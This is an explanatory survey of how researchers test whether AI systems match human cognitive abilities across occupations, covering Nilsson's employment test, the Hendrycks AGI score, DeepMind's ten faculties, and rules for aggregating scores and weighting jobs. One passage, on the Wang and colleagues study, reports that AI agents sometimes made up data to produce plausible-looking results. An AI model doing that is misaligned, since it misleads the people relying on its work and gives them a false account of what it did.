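# Tests for whether AI systems match human cognitive capabilities across occupations

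## What a test across occupations has to settle

Researchers have compared artificial intelligence with human intelligence since the field began, usually on one task at a time, such as a chess match or a conversation. Comparing them across the whole range of work that people do for a living is much harder. A machine that did well in that comparison would have a good claim to be called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system about as capable and as general as a human, although definitions differ on which humans and which tasks. To make the comparison, testers have to define human cognitive functions, which are broad kinds of mental work such as memory or reasoning, precisely enough to test them. They also have to measure the system's breadth, meaning the share of occupations, or of the work within them, that it can do to a stated standard.

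### Nilsson's employment test

In the best-known test of machine intelligence, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the early leaders of AI, proposed replacing it with an "employment test". A program would pass by doing the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress along the way. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) points out that both tests are practical in spirit, though Nilsson's tests useful work rather than the imitation of a person.

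Nilsson meant all paid work, from unskilled labour to management. His sample came from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs, and included paralegal, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. The Foresight Institute, a technology think tank that reprinted the central passage, noted that some of these jobs take years of training while others are open to almost anyone. It added that the housekeeper's job alone includes the "coffee test", in which a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Nilsson expected colleagues to call the test far too difficult, but humans do all of these jobs, and his reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

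The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes him as saying that testers can ignore whether anyone has automated a job and ask only whether they could. He reasoned that many present jobs will probably disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. Employment statistics therefore cannot settle the matter, because cost, law or customers' preference for a person can preserve a job that a machine could do, and jobs also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI.

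Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, thought that human-level AI might be too modest a goal, since programs already beat people in many areas. They added that airplanes fly without mimicking birds and that human cognition is not in short supply. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), his history of the field, Nilsson granted that machines did some things better but answered that nobody yet knew how to automate a great many other human skills. He thought researchers would keep trying because employers would like something cheaper than people, however many people are available, and because building models of the brain's functions is a way to understand it. The point about birds is a stronger objection to Turing's test than to Nilsson's employment test, which a machine can pass by any method.

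That freedom means the fraction of jobs could rise because engineers wrote a thousand separate programs, one per job, which Nilsson did not want. He argued for a single general-purpose, "educable" system that could learn any of the thousands of jobs humans do, starting with a minimal though still extensive set of built-in capabilities. Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) foresaw general programs that would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. In 1996 he challenged builders to produce a robot errand-runner for an ordinary office building. It had to do or learn whatever the occupants might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, and to stay on the job for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming.

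*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives a good example of a system that needs re-engineering for each new kind of task. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, but moving its technology to call-centre support would have taken substantial reprogramming, plus people to score the relevant data. The paper likened this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. A thousand versions of Watson, each engineered for a different job, could pass the employment test as Nilsson worded it. To test for the system he wanted, evaluators would also have to record how much work the engineers did between one job and the next.

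### Jobs, people and the standard of a match

Turning the proposal into a test someone could run requires deciding which functions or jobs count, which humans to compare with, how well the AI must perform, and whether to test an AI model alone or a whole system with tools and memory. Nilsson left most of these choices open.

For jobs, a common starting point is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 900 occupations, with the tasks that make up each one and the abilities it requires. The version that Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) used in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* held 923 occupations and 18,796 task requirements. They wanted to compare people with AI agents, programs that carry out many-step computer work on their own, so they kept only the tasks people do on computers: 2,131 of them, from 287 occupations. That is under a third of the occupations and about a ninth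 of the tasks. The dishwasher and the roofer's helper have gone before any testing starts. The five skills they then studied cover, by their estimate, 71.9% of the daily tasks in those 287 occupations, a figure that sounds very different to a reader who has lost track of what it is a percentage of. (Counting jobs, tasks or workers also gives different fractions, a problem with a literature of its own.)

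Other researchers organize tests by cognitive faculty and leave occupations out. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties and proposes a battery of tests for each.

A test across occupations needs a human baseline, the scores of a described group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. The choice of group is not obvious. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education, arguing that real-world situations draw on abilities that mature in adulthood and improve with schooling. Wang and colleagues hired three freelancers for each task, all with current professional experience in the skill. These groups set quite different standards, since a system could reason about contracts better than most people who finished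 high school and still be a poor paralegal.

Across many occupations the difficulty gets worse, because no individual can serve as the comparison. MIRI imagined giving machines a vocational exam for each economically important job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It conceded that this was a bit unfair, because probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams. Unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. The employment test in effect compares one machine with an entire workforce, with each person doing their own job. No living person could come close to meeting that standard, so "human-level" is an odd name for it.

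A test also has to set the standard a machine must meet. Nilsson's standard, "acceptably", leaves that decision to whoever judges the work. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasts, distinguished two readings of "human-level". The first requires the machine to be at least as good as a human at everything, but by the time its weakest skill reaches that level, its other skills may be so much better that the machine looks very superhuman. The second requires it only to be competitive with a human overall, so it may lack some human skills. AI Impacts found the second reading hard to define precisely, because companies will already pay more for some machines than for a person, and by that measure a microscope might count as superhuman.

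The two readings differ mainly because AI systems have what researchers call a jagged profile, scoring far above human level on some abilities and below it on others. An average hides the low scores, so Burnell and colleagues want to place a system on the human distribution separately for each of their ten faculties. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the human sample on every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

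Speed and price also complicate the standard. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 worked at least 88% faster than the human professionals and cost over 90% less. But their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to produce a plausible result. Some employers might still choose the cheaper work for some tasks. A tester who says only that a system "can do" the work has decided, without saying so, whether worse but cheaper work counts.

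### Model or system

A model is the trained network alone. People nearly always use a system, which combines the model with standing instructions, tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, some form of memory, and the software that connects these parts (developers call it the harness). Evaluators used to test models, but Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers increasingly keep the inner workings private and the parts may not be cleanly separable anyway. Even if they were, the model's score alone would not represent how the system performs in use. They add that the human brain is itself a set of connected modules. Their argument is strong for tests across occupations, because workers are also judged on what they do with their tools, as accountants are with spreadsheets.

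This approach has a drawback, which the same researchers acknowledge. The score now depends on the harness, so a model can score higher because somebody wrote better software around it, even though the model itself has not changed. Tools can also change what a test measures. In their example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system can use the internet. They say human participants should at least have the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but the test still does not measure memory, and a tester who wants to measure it will have to deny search to both the system and the people.

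A test can at least help show whether the harness, the software around a model, affects performance. Wang and colleagues ran two commercial agents, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, and an open-source one, OpenHands. They ran OpenHands first with a GPT model and then with a Claude model, the model families behind the two commercial agents. If two agents with related models perform differently, the harness may be the reason.

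Nilsson would presumably have favored testing whole systems. He hoped for a machine that was "habile", meaning able to learn to use smart tools as humans do. The learning matters because if engineers write a new harness for every occupation, they are building a special-purpose system like Watson for each job, and a high fraction of jobs passed reflects the engineers' versatility as much as the model's. A test across occupations should use the same harness throughout or report what changed.

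### Testing abilities or testing work

To find out whether a system can do a job, evaluators can test the abilities the work requires or test the work itself. An ability is a narrow, testable part of a cognitive function, such as recalling a list after a delay.

Suppose a woman phones her mobile operator's customer service line, angry because the company has charged her twice. A tester on the ability route would list what the job demands, using O\*NET as a guide, and test each item separately. The tester would check whether the system can understand speech over a bad line, recall after ten minutes the account details she gave at the start, apply a refund rule to a case the rule's author never thought of, and tell that she is angry. The result is a cognitive profile, which lists the system's score on each item beside a human baseline. A tester on the work route would give the system the call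 itself, or a realistic copy, along with the billing software and the policy manual. Graders would then check whether the system issued the right refund and whether the caller was satisfied, and compare the outcome with what employed representatives did on the same case.

The ability route gives results that apply to many occupations. A weak memory score counts against a system as a receptionist or a paralegal too, and it may explain why the refund went wrong. The work route tests the job directly. If the system handles a fair sample of calls as well as the staff do, its memory matters much less, at least for that call centre. Burnell and colleagues see the two as complementary. They would use cognitive tests to explain failures, and trials on real workflows to inform deployment and predict economic effects. They also acknowledge that the link between their ten faculties and performance in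 practical tasks still needs empirical work.

Phillip Ackerman, a psychologist writing for the OECD, observes that traditional ability tests are designed to capture what makes people differ in learning and performance, and reveal little about whether someone can do a particular task outside the test. He gives the example of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of non-verbal reasoning puzzles with obvious limits as a predictor of job performance.

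A test may also lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is named after. A multiple-choice quiz on empathy, for instance, might measure only whether the test-taker knows which reply sounds kind. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist also writing for the OECD, explains that the risk is greater with machines because human tests were designed to tell people apart or to judge a human candidate's fitness. Such a test can safely leave out whatever nearly every candidate can do. An examiner of trainee accountants doesn't need to check that they can follow a conversation or notice that a page is upside down. Examiners can't safely assume such abilities in a jagged machine, and MIRI's vocational exams would have the same problem.

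Another worry is contamination, which means that the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the system's training data. A good score may then show little more than recall of the answers. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test sets that developers never see, with an outside party to audit both the tasks and the results. Samples of work can leak in the same way, but cheating is a little harder to define there because some memorization is part of doing a job well. Memorizing the graded calls in a customer-service test is cheating, even though a good representative may know the policy manual by heart.

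The main problem with the work route is its cost. Wang and colleagues judged that studying thousands of tasks would be prohibitively expensive, so they ran sixteen, chosen to represent skills that many occupations share. Their estimate that the results bear on 287 occupations depends on those skills carrying over, so that someone who analyses data well for a finance department can also do it for an administrative office. This may well be true of people, but for an AI system it is an assumption about abilities and how far they carry over, and the work route had seemed to avoid such assumptions.

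## How human cognitive functions are turned into measurable abilities

Testers who want to know which abilities carry over from one job to another need a list of specific abilities to check, because "memory" and "reasoning" are too broad to test directly. To test memory, for example, a tester has to pick one kind of memory, find a task that depends on it, decide how to score the task, and find out how people do on it. Each of these choices can change the verdict on the same system.

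### From memory to a list of words

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) works through most of these steps in detail. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The paper proposes a way to score AI systems on the abilities that intelligence tests measure in people. It splits memory into three broad abilities. Working memory holds and manipulates information in active attention, such as a phone number while dialling. Long-term storage takes in new information and keeps it. Long-term retrieval accesses stored knowledge quickly and accurately.

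Each broad ability then divides into narrower ones. Storage, for example, divides into associative memory (linking a name to a face), meaningful memory (keeping the gist of a story) and verbatim memory (reproducing something exactly). Verbatim memory divides again into memory for short sequences, sets and visual designs. A task that someone could run appears only at this level. The tester presents 10 to 20 words and, after "48 hours' worth of experiences", asks the system to name them in any order.

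The tester has to ask in a new session, with outside tools such as internet search switched off. A language model can reread everything in its context window, the text available to it in the current session. If the words were still there, the task would measure working memory instead of storage. The phrase about experiences presumably refers to the amount of material the system handles in between, since two idle days would not affect a program.

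To pass, a system must reach 90% on both recall, the share of the list that it names, and precision, the share of its answers that were on the list. Without the precision rule, a system could pass by naming every word in the dictionary. If the list has fifteen words, a system that names fourteen of them and adds one wrong word scores 93% on both measures and passes. If it adds three wrong words, its precision drops to 14 out of 17, or 82%, and it fails. Recalling sets of this kind is worth one point out of 100 in the final score.

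The comparison with people is the weak step here because Hendrycks and colleagues set the 90% mark without reporting how adults do on the task. Many well-educated adults who saw fifteen words once would probably not recall fourteen of them two days later, so the pass mark may be stricter than the human standard it represents. To establish a human baseline, a tester could show the same list to a few hundred adults, test them after a comparable delay, and report what share of them the system beat.

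### How psychologists arrived at these abilities

The division of memory into storage, retrieval and other parts comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on more than a century of research into how people's scores on different tests are related. In a typical study, psychologists give a large group of people a few dozen short tests and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, meaning how far the people who do well on one also do well on the other. If scores for recalling words closely tracked scores for recalling drawings, but both correlated only weakly with scores for mentally rotating shapes, the psychologists would infer that the two recall tests draw on an ability that the rotation test mostly doesn't.

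A method called factor analysis treats a person's score on each test as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus a remainder specific to that test. It finds the weights that best reproduce the correlations among all the tests. Researchers then name each factor based on the tests that have large weights on it.

Carroll's version has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as associative memory and spatial scanning. The middle level contains about ten broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, and visual and auditory processing. The top level is a single general factor, g, included because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Hendrycks and colleagues note that almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-to-one have moved towards CHC theory since the late 1990s.

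These factors describe how people differ, and AI systems may differ in other ways. José Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, points out that one human ability can cover two quite different things merely because they occur together in our species. Similar things can also be classed as separate abilities because different parts of the human brain handle them. He adds that some of the ten broad factors, such as processing speed, are not really abilities. He and Karina Vold therefore drew up a separate list of fourteen abilities for people and machines. Their main test for separating two abilities was whether some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other.

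AI systems combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that people rarely do. A language model can produce hundreds of facts and ideas from its training but remember nothing of yesterday's conversation, a combination otherwise seen in patients with amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They say reasoning puzzles predict how people will do on many other tests but may not do so for AI, so they give reasoning no more weight than any other domain. CHC theory is still a sensible source of abilities to test, because it covers a wide range and comes with decades of test design. However, a machine's score on one task in a group may not predict its scores on the others.

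### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a "well-educated adult" in the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency in them. They use ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how. It describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may therefore reach different totals.

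The standard of a "well-educated adult" is a composite of separate thresholds. For scientific knowledge, the pass mark is the top grade in any two of physics, chemistry and biology in the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. Algebra and geometry questions go up to the level of school mathematics competitions. Inductive reasoning, or inferring a rule from examples, is tested with private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, and the system's score is compared with those of a human population. A score below the 50th percentile earns no points, one from the 50th to the 90th earns one point, and a higher score earns two. Verbal and visual puzzles are marked separately. Other marks are accuracy levels on existing AI benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that a total of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" across every tested dimension. That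 is more than a college degree implies, and few graduates would achieve it.

They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each domain has a maximum of 10 points.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
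| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Most of the 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics, and the ability to handle images and sound. Neither model scored any points on long-term storage. On retrieval, both did well enough on fluency, the quick production of ideas and words, but got none of the four points for accuracy, which required a rate of invented answers below 5% on a factual quiz called SimpleQA. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) puts GPT-5's rate above 30%. Cutting that rate to 6% would still have earned no accuracy points, so the score can miss a good deal of progress.

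An article by Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott also suggests that a low score in one domain can partly reflect a weakness in another. GPT-5 lost points on reasoning because it did badly on Raven's puzzles presented as pictures. When testers described the same puzzles in words, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. In a related set of visual puzzles, models did much worse when an engineer enlarged the grids without changing the logic. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining weakness is probably in perception. This is a failure of construct validity, because the reasoning test was partly measuring visual perception.

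In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's web page, although OpenAI and its competitors had released several stronger models. Khoja, in an article with Hiscott, forecast a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he said that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it act as an agent, but he doubted it would reach 100%.

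Todd's remark about memory again raises the question of whether to test the model alone or the whole system. Suppose an assistant saves notes in a file and rereads them at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues would have to decide whether that file is an outside tool, which their memory tests forbid. If the file came built in, Google DeepMind's researchers would count it as part of the system. The decision could greatly affect scores. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, against several proposed tests of general intelligence, including ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

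### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also arrived at ten headings, but they drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought as well as correlations between test scores. Eight of the headings are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites of several basic faculties. The framework covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does so or whether it is conscious.

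Burnell and colleagues sort memory mostly by what a system has to remember. They avoid the division into short-term and long-term memory because it describes mechanisms of the human brain that a machine may not share. Semantic memory covers facts about the world, episodic memory covers particular events, and procedural memory covers the steps of a skill. Prospective memory means remembering to do something at the right time, such as buying milk at the shop. They also include forgetting, since a memory full of outdated information is hard to use. They place working memory under executive functions because it also needs attention and sometimes reasoning.

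The word list would probably fall under episodic memory, but a system could fail it either by forgetting the words or by never learning them, and learning is a separate faculty. To tell which happened, a tester has to ask for the words twice, once soon after presenting them and again after the delay.

The taxonomy's reasoning category includes deduction (drawing a conclusion that must follow), induction (generalising from cases), abduction (finding the likeliest explanation), analogy and mathematical reasoning. A customer service representative might use abduction to work out why a caller's bill shows two charges, and deduction to apply the refund rule. Social cognition includes reading faces and tones of voice, working out what other people believe or want, cooperating, negotiating, persuading and deceiving. Burnell and colleagues include persuasion and deception because people have these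 abilities, though they note that both may count as harmful capabilities.

Social ability is much more prominent here than in the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across other domains, placing a question about empathy under common sense and facial expressions under image recognition. Working out what someone else believes is worth two points in 100, so a system that can't do this could still score 98%, even though it would do badly at jobs such as marriage counselling.

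In the proposed testing, the system first takes a wide range of private tasks. The representative sample of adults described earlier then takes the same tasks under the same conditions, and the testers calculate what percentage of those adults the system beat on each faculty. On the word list, for example, a system that remembered more words than 62% of the adults would be at the 62nd percentile.

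Testers could produce one score per faculty by simply combining the results of many tasks, or by fitting a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. Burnell and colleagues want an estimate of uncertainty in either case, because an AI system can give very different answers to the same question, and a badly worded prompt can hide an ability it has.

The taxonomy's ten faculties do not include speed, propensities or creativity. Speed is partly mental but also depends on hardware and network connections, so the plan is to measure it alongside every faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues instead give speed a tenth of the score. Propensities are what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, whereas the taxonomy covers what it can do. An employer would care about both. Creativity is left out because researchers disagree about what it is, and judging the quality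 of a new kind of work is subjective. Some of its ingredients, including flexible thinking and knowledge of the world, are already in the taxonomy.

The main limitation of the DeepMind framework is that nobody has yet published a full set of results from it, and the profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems. Good tests were scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of these abilities. The framework addresses the weak step in the AGI score by measuring real people, but the AGI score has already produced numbers that critics can examine.

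### Ways of combining the scores

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90%. This scoring is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. Weakest-link scoring is stricter still, with the result set by the lowest required ability. Another strict rule would require the system to reach the human median in every domain. The table compares this system with two others, assuming the median person scores 80% in each domain.

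| Hypothetical system | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score | At least the human median everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% | No |
| All ten domains at 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | Yes |

The system in the bottom row, which has even scores, has the lowest arithmetic mean but scores highest under every other rule. The geometric mean is unstable near zero. It is 0% for the first system and 79% for the second, which is barely better.

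The argument for letting AI systems compensate for weak abilities is that people do so all the time. Someone with a poor memory may keep a diary and do an excellent job. Similarly, AI developers put an entire project's documents into a model's context window, using working memory in place of the long-term storage the model lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and object that this one is expensive and doesn't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. But their objection is about particular tasks, and an employer would judge a workaround such as a diary by whether the person keeps their appointments.

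Many tasks need several abilities at once, and strength in one can't always make up for the absence of another. A system that speaks well but can't understand speech can't handle a phone call. Khoja and Hiscott say that a full system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, though the AGI score that Khoja helped to design is a simple sum. In their paper on the score, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a form of "amnesia" would severely limit a system that scored 90% in total but zero on long-term storage.

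Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes rescoring the published results with a stricter rule. It uses the generalized mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent p. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, it is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, equals the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest single score as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati averages the results over every p from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's drops from 58% to 24%. Fourati's starting figure of 58% for GPT-5 is one point above the published total. The hypothetical system with nine perfect domains and one zero would score a little under 40%.

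Fourati argues that the lower figures are more realistic because they are closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard puzzle benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and the same argument would support an even lower figure if the puzzles were harder.

A more serious technical problem is that some of the means break down when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces zero with one millionth. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% in the paper only because of this replacement, since the true value is zero. Using a number a hundred times smaller would give about 10%.

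Strict scoring rules, which give a system zero overall if it scores zero in any domain, depend heavily on small decisions by the testers. If GPT-5 had passed just one of the storage tests, recalling sets, its storage score would have risen from 0 to 1 point out of 10, its published total from 57% to 58%, and its geometric mean from 0% to 49%. The boundaries between domains matter nearly as much. Hernández-Orallo's table of the CHC abilities lists long-term storage and retrieval as a single factor. If Hendrycks and colleagues had averaged the two into one domain, GPT-5 would have had nine domain scores, with an arithmetic mean of 61% and a geometric mean of 54%. Testers who use a strict rule need very good reasons for treating the domain with the zero as separate, and correlations among human test scores do not provide them.

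Requiring a system to reach the human median on all ten faculties avoids this arithmetic, but most people would fail that test. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only about one adult in a thousand would pass. They are related, so the true share is higher, but still a minority. A system could therefore fail the test and be as capable as a typical person, who also falls below the median on some faculties.

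Weakest-link scoring for a particular occupation makes the most sense when it covers only the abilities the job requires, each with its own minimum. A proofreader, for example, does not need to hear. To score this way, evaluators need a good understanding of what each job demands and which shortfalls a worker can make up for with tools or help.

### The case for a single number

A single number is easy to follow over time. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, combines many benchmarks into one scale so that readers can compare models released years apart. A number also gives people something definite to dispute. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. As AGI Society observed, neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Khoja's forecast, by contrast, could be proven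 wrong. A single scale loses little information if abilities mostly rise together, and there is some statistical support for this. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research from 2024 which found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in training.

The domain scores don't all rise together. Long-term storage stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while mathematics rose from 4 points to 10. Each domain is weighted at 10% to reflect ignorance about which domains matter most, and the authors say that other weightings could be reasonable. Todd suspects that even a total score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to benchmark.

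The total score is least useful for questions about occupations, because two systems that both score 57% could have opposite strengths and suit different jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they recommend reporting the cognitive profile alongside it. Fourati also thinks that no single figure, including the one in Fourati's own paper, can capture general intelligence.

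A profile is clearly better for this purpose, though each of its ten scores can hide weaknesses just as a single overall score can. GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, with full marks for transcribing speech, two points out of three for the quality of its own voice, and zero for distinguishing speech sounds, keeping a rhythm and judging music. When Fourati combined those parts with a geometric mean, the score fell from 60% to almost zero. The zeros would matter to a music school, though a firm that transcribes interviews could ignore them.

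## How breadth across occupations can be counted

A tester can combine verdicts as different as the music school's and the transcription firm's by reporting the fraction of jobs a system can do, as Nilsson proposed. To calculate that fraction, the tester must first decide what to count (occupations, tasks, hours of work or wages), how much weight to give each one, and how much of a job the system must be able to do for the job to count.

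### A town with four occupations

In an example with invented figures, 1,000 people in a town work in four occupations, each with a list of ten tasks. A tester has tried an AI system on every task and picked one task that defines each occupation: proofreaders correct text, customer service representatives settle complaints, cleaners clean, and radiologists read scans.

| Occupation | Workers | Yearly wage | Tasks passed, out of 10 | Passes the defining task? |
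|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreader | 20 | $50,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Customer service representative | 300 | $40,000 | 8 | No |
| Cleaner | 600 | $30,000 | 1 | No |
| Radiologist | 80 | $350,000 | 4 | Yes |

The strictest rule counts an occupation only if the system passes all ten tasks. Proofreading is the only one of the four occupations that qualifies, so the count is 25%. But proofreaders make up 2% of the workers and earn about 2% of the town's total pay ($1 million of $59 million).

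Under a looser rule, an occupation counts if the system passes more than half of its tasks, which adds customer service. If the system has to pass only the occupation's defining task, customer service is excluded again and radiology counts. The tester could also drop the threshold and credit each occupation with the share of its tasks that the system passes, so that radiology counts as 40% done.

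| Rule | Occupations weighted equally | Weighted by workers | Weighted by wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 25% | 2% | 2% |
| More than half the tasks | 50% | 32% | 22% |
| The defining task | 50% | 10% | 49% |
| Share of tasks, no threshold | 58% | 35% | 40% |

The same system scores from 2% to 58%, depending on how breadth is counted. Whether we count workers or wages affects the score most under the defining-task rule, because radiologists are 8% of the workers but receive 47% of the pay.

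None of these figures accounts for how long each task takes. Suppose the two tasks that the system fails in customer service fill 50% of working time, the four it passes in radiology fill 70%, and the one it passes in cleaning, ordering supplies, fills 1%. If everyone works the same hours, the system can do tasks that fill 23% of the town's working hours, compared with 35% when every task on a list counts equally. When the share is weighted by pay, accounting for time raises it from 40% to 45%.

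Task lists are also somewhat arbitrary. If the compilers had split "reading scans" into four tasks, for X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound, the radiologist's list would have 13 tasks and the system would pass seven. Radiology would then meet the more-than-half rule, and the system's share of the town's pay would rise from 22% to 69%. Lists of occupations have the same problem, since a database with ten kinds of engineer and one kind of cleaner counts engineering ten times. Counting skills instead doesn't help much. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Commission's database has about 14,000 skills and that it is hard to shorten such a list in a principled way.

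The best way to weight occupations depends on the question. An estimate of how many people AI could affect should weight them by workers or hours, and an estimate of the effect on the national wage bill should weight them by pay. For general capability, equal weights are probably best, because failing at a common job doesn't make a system less general than failing at a rare one. The tester would first need to group similar occupations, so that the ten kinds of engineer don't dominate the result.

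### How much of a job is enough

The all-tasks rule fits the question of whether a machine could replace a worker without anyone's help. It is very strict, since one minor failure rules out the whole job even if a colleague could easily take over that task. The share-of-tasks approach is too lenient because it assumes employers can always divide up a job.

The essay *On Jaggedness* argues that in messy jobs, where tasks are hard to separate, an employer may have to give all of them to either a person or a machine. If the machine does some tasks very well and others badly, the gains will be limited because nobody can trust it with the whole job. Customer service may be one such job. A single phone call can involve finding an account, explaining a bill and settling a complaint, so a system that passes eight out of ten tasks may be able to finish far fewer than 80% of the calls.

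A similar problem arises when tasks are done in sequence. Suppose a system succeeds at each of ten tasks 95% of the time. It would pass all ten if each were marked separately with a pass mark of 90%, but if its failures are independent, it would get through the whole sequence without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

The defining-task rule works well when the remaining tasks are easy to hand over, but people can disagree about which task defines a job. If the tester had decided that answering routine questions defined customer service, and the system could do this, the system's share of the town's workers under this rule would have been 40% instead of 10%.

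Employers can also redefine jobs. *On Jaggedness* notes that current job definitions reflect the economics of a time before AI, and that firms may now have a strong incentive to make jobs easier to split. Breadth could then rise even if the AI did not improve. In their 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems are more likely to complement workers, who keep an advantage wherever the system is weak. They expect more even systems to have little effect until they become cheaper than workers, and then perhaps to replace those workers quickly. If that is right, two systems that can do the same average share of tasks could have very different effects on employment.

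### Narrow, general and the levels in between

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, counts cognitive tasks instead of occupations. Its "Levels of AGI" grid rates performance and generality separately. Performance has five levels above zero. Generality has two categories: narrow systems, which handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

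| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
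| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so the grid compares a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This sets a higher standard than comparison with a representative sample of adults, and it suits occupations better because employers compare a candidate with others who can do the work.

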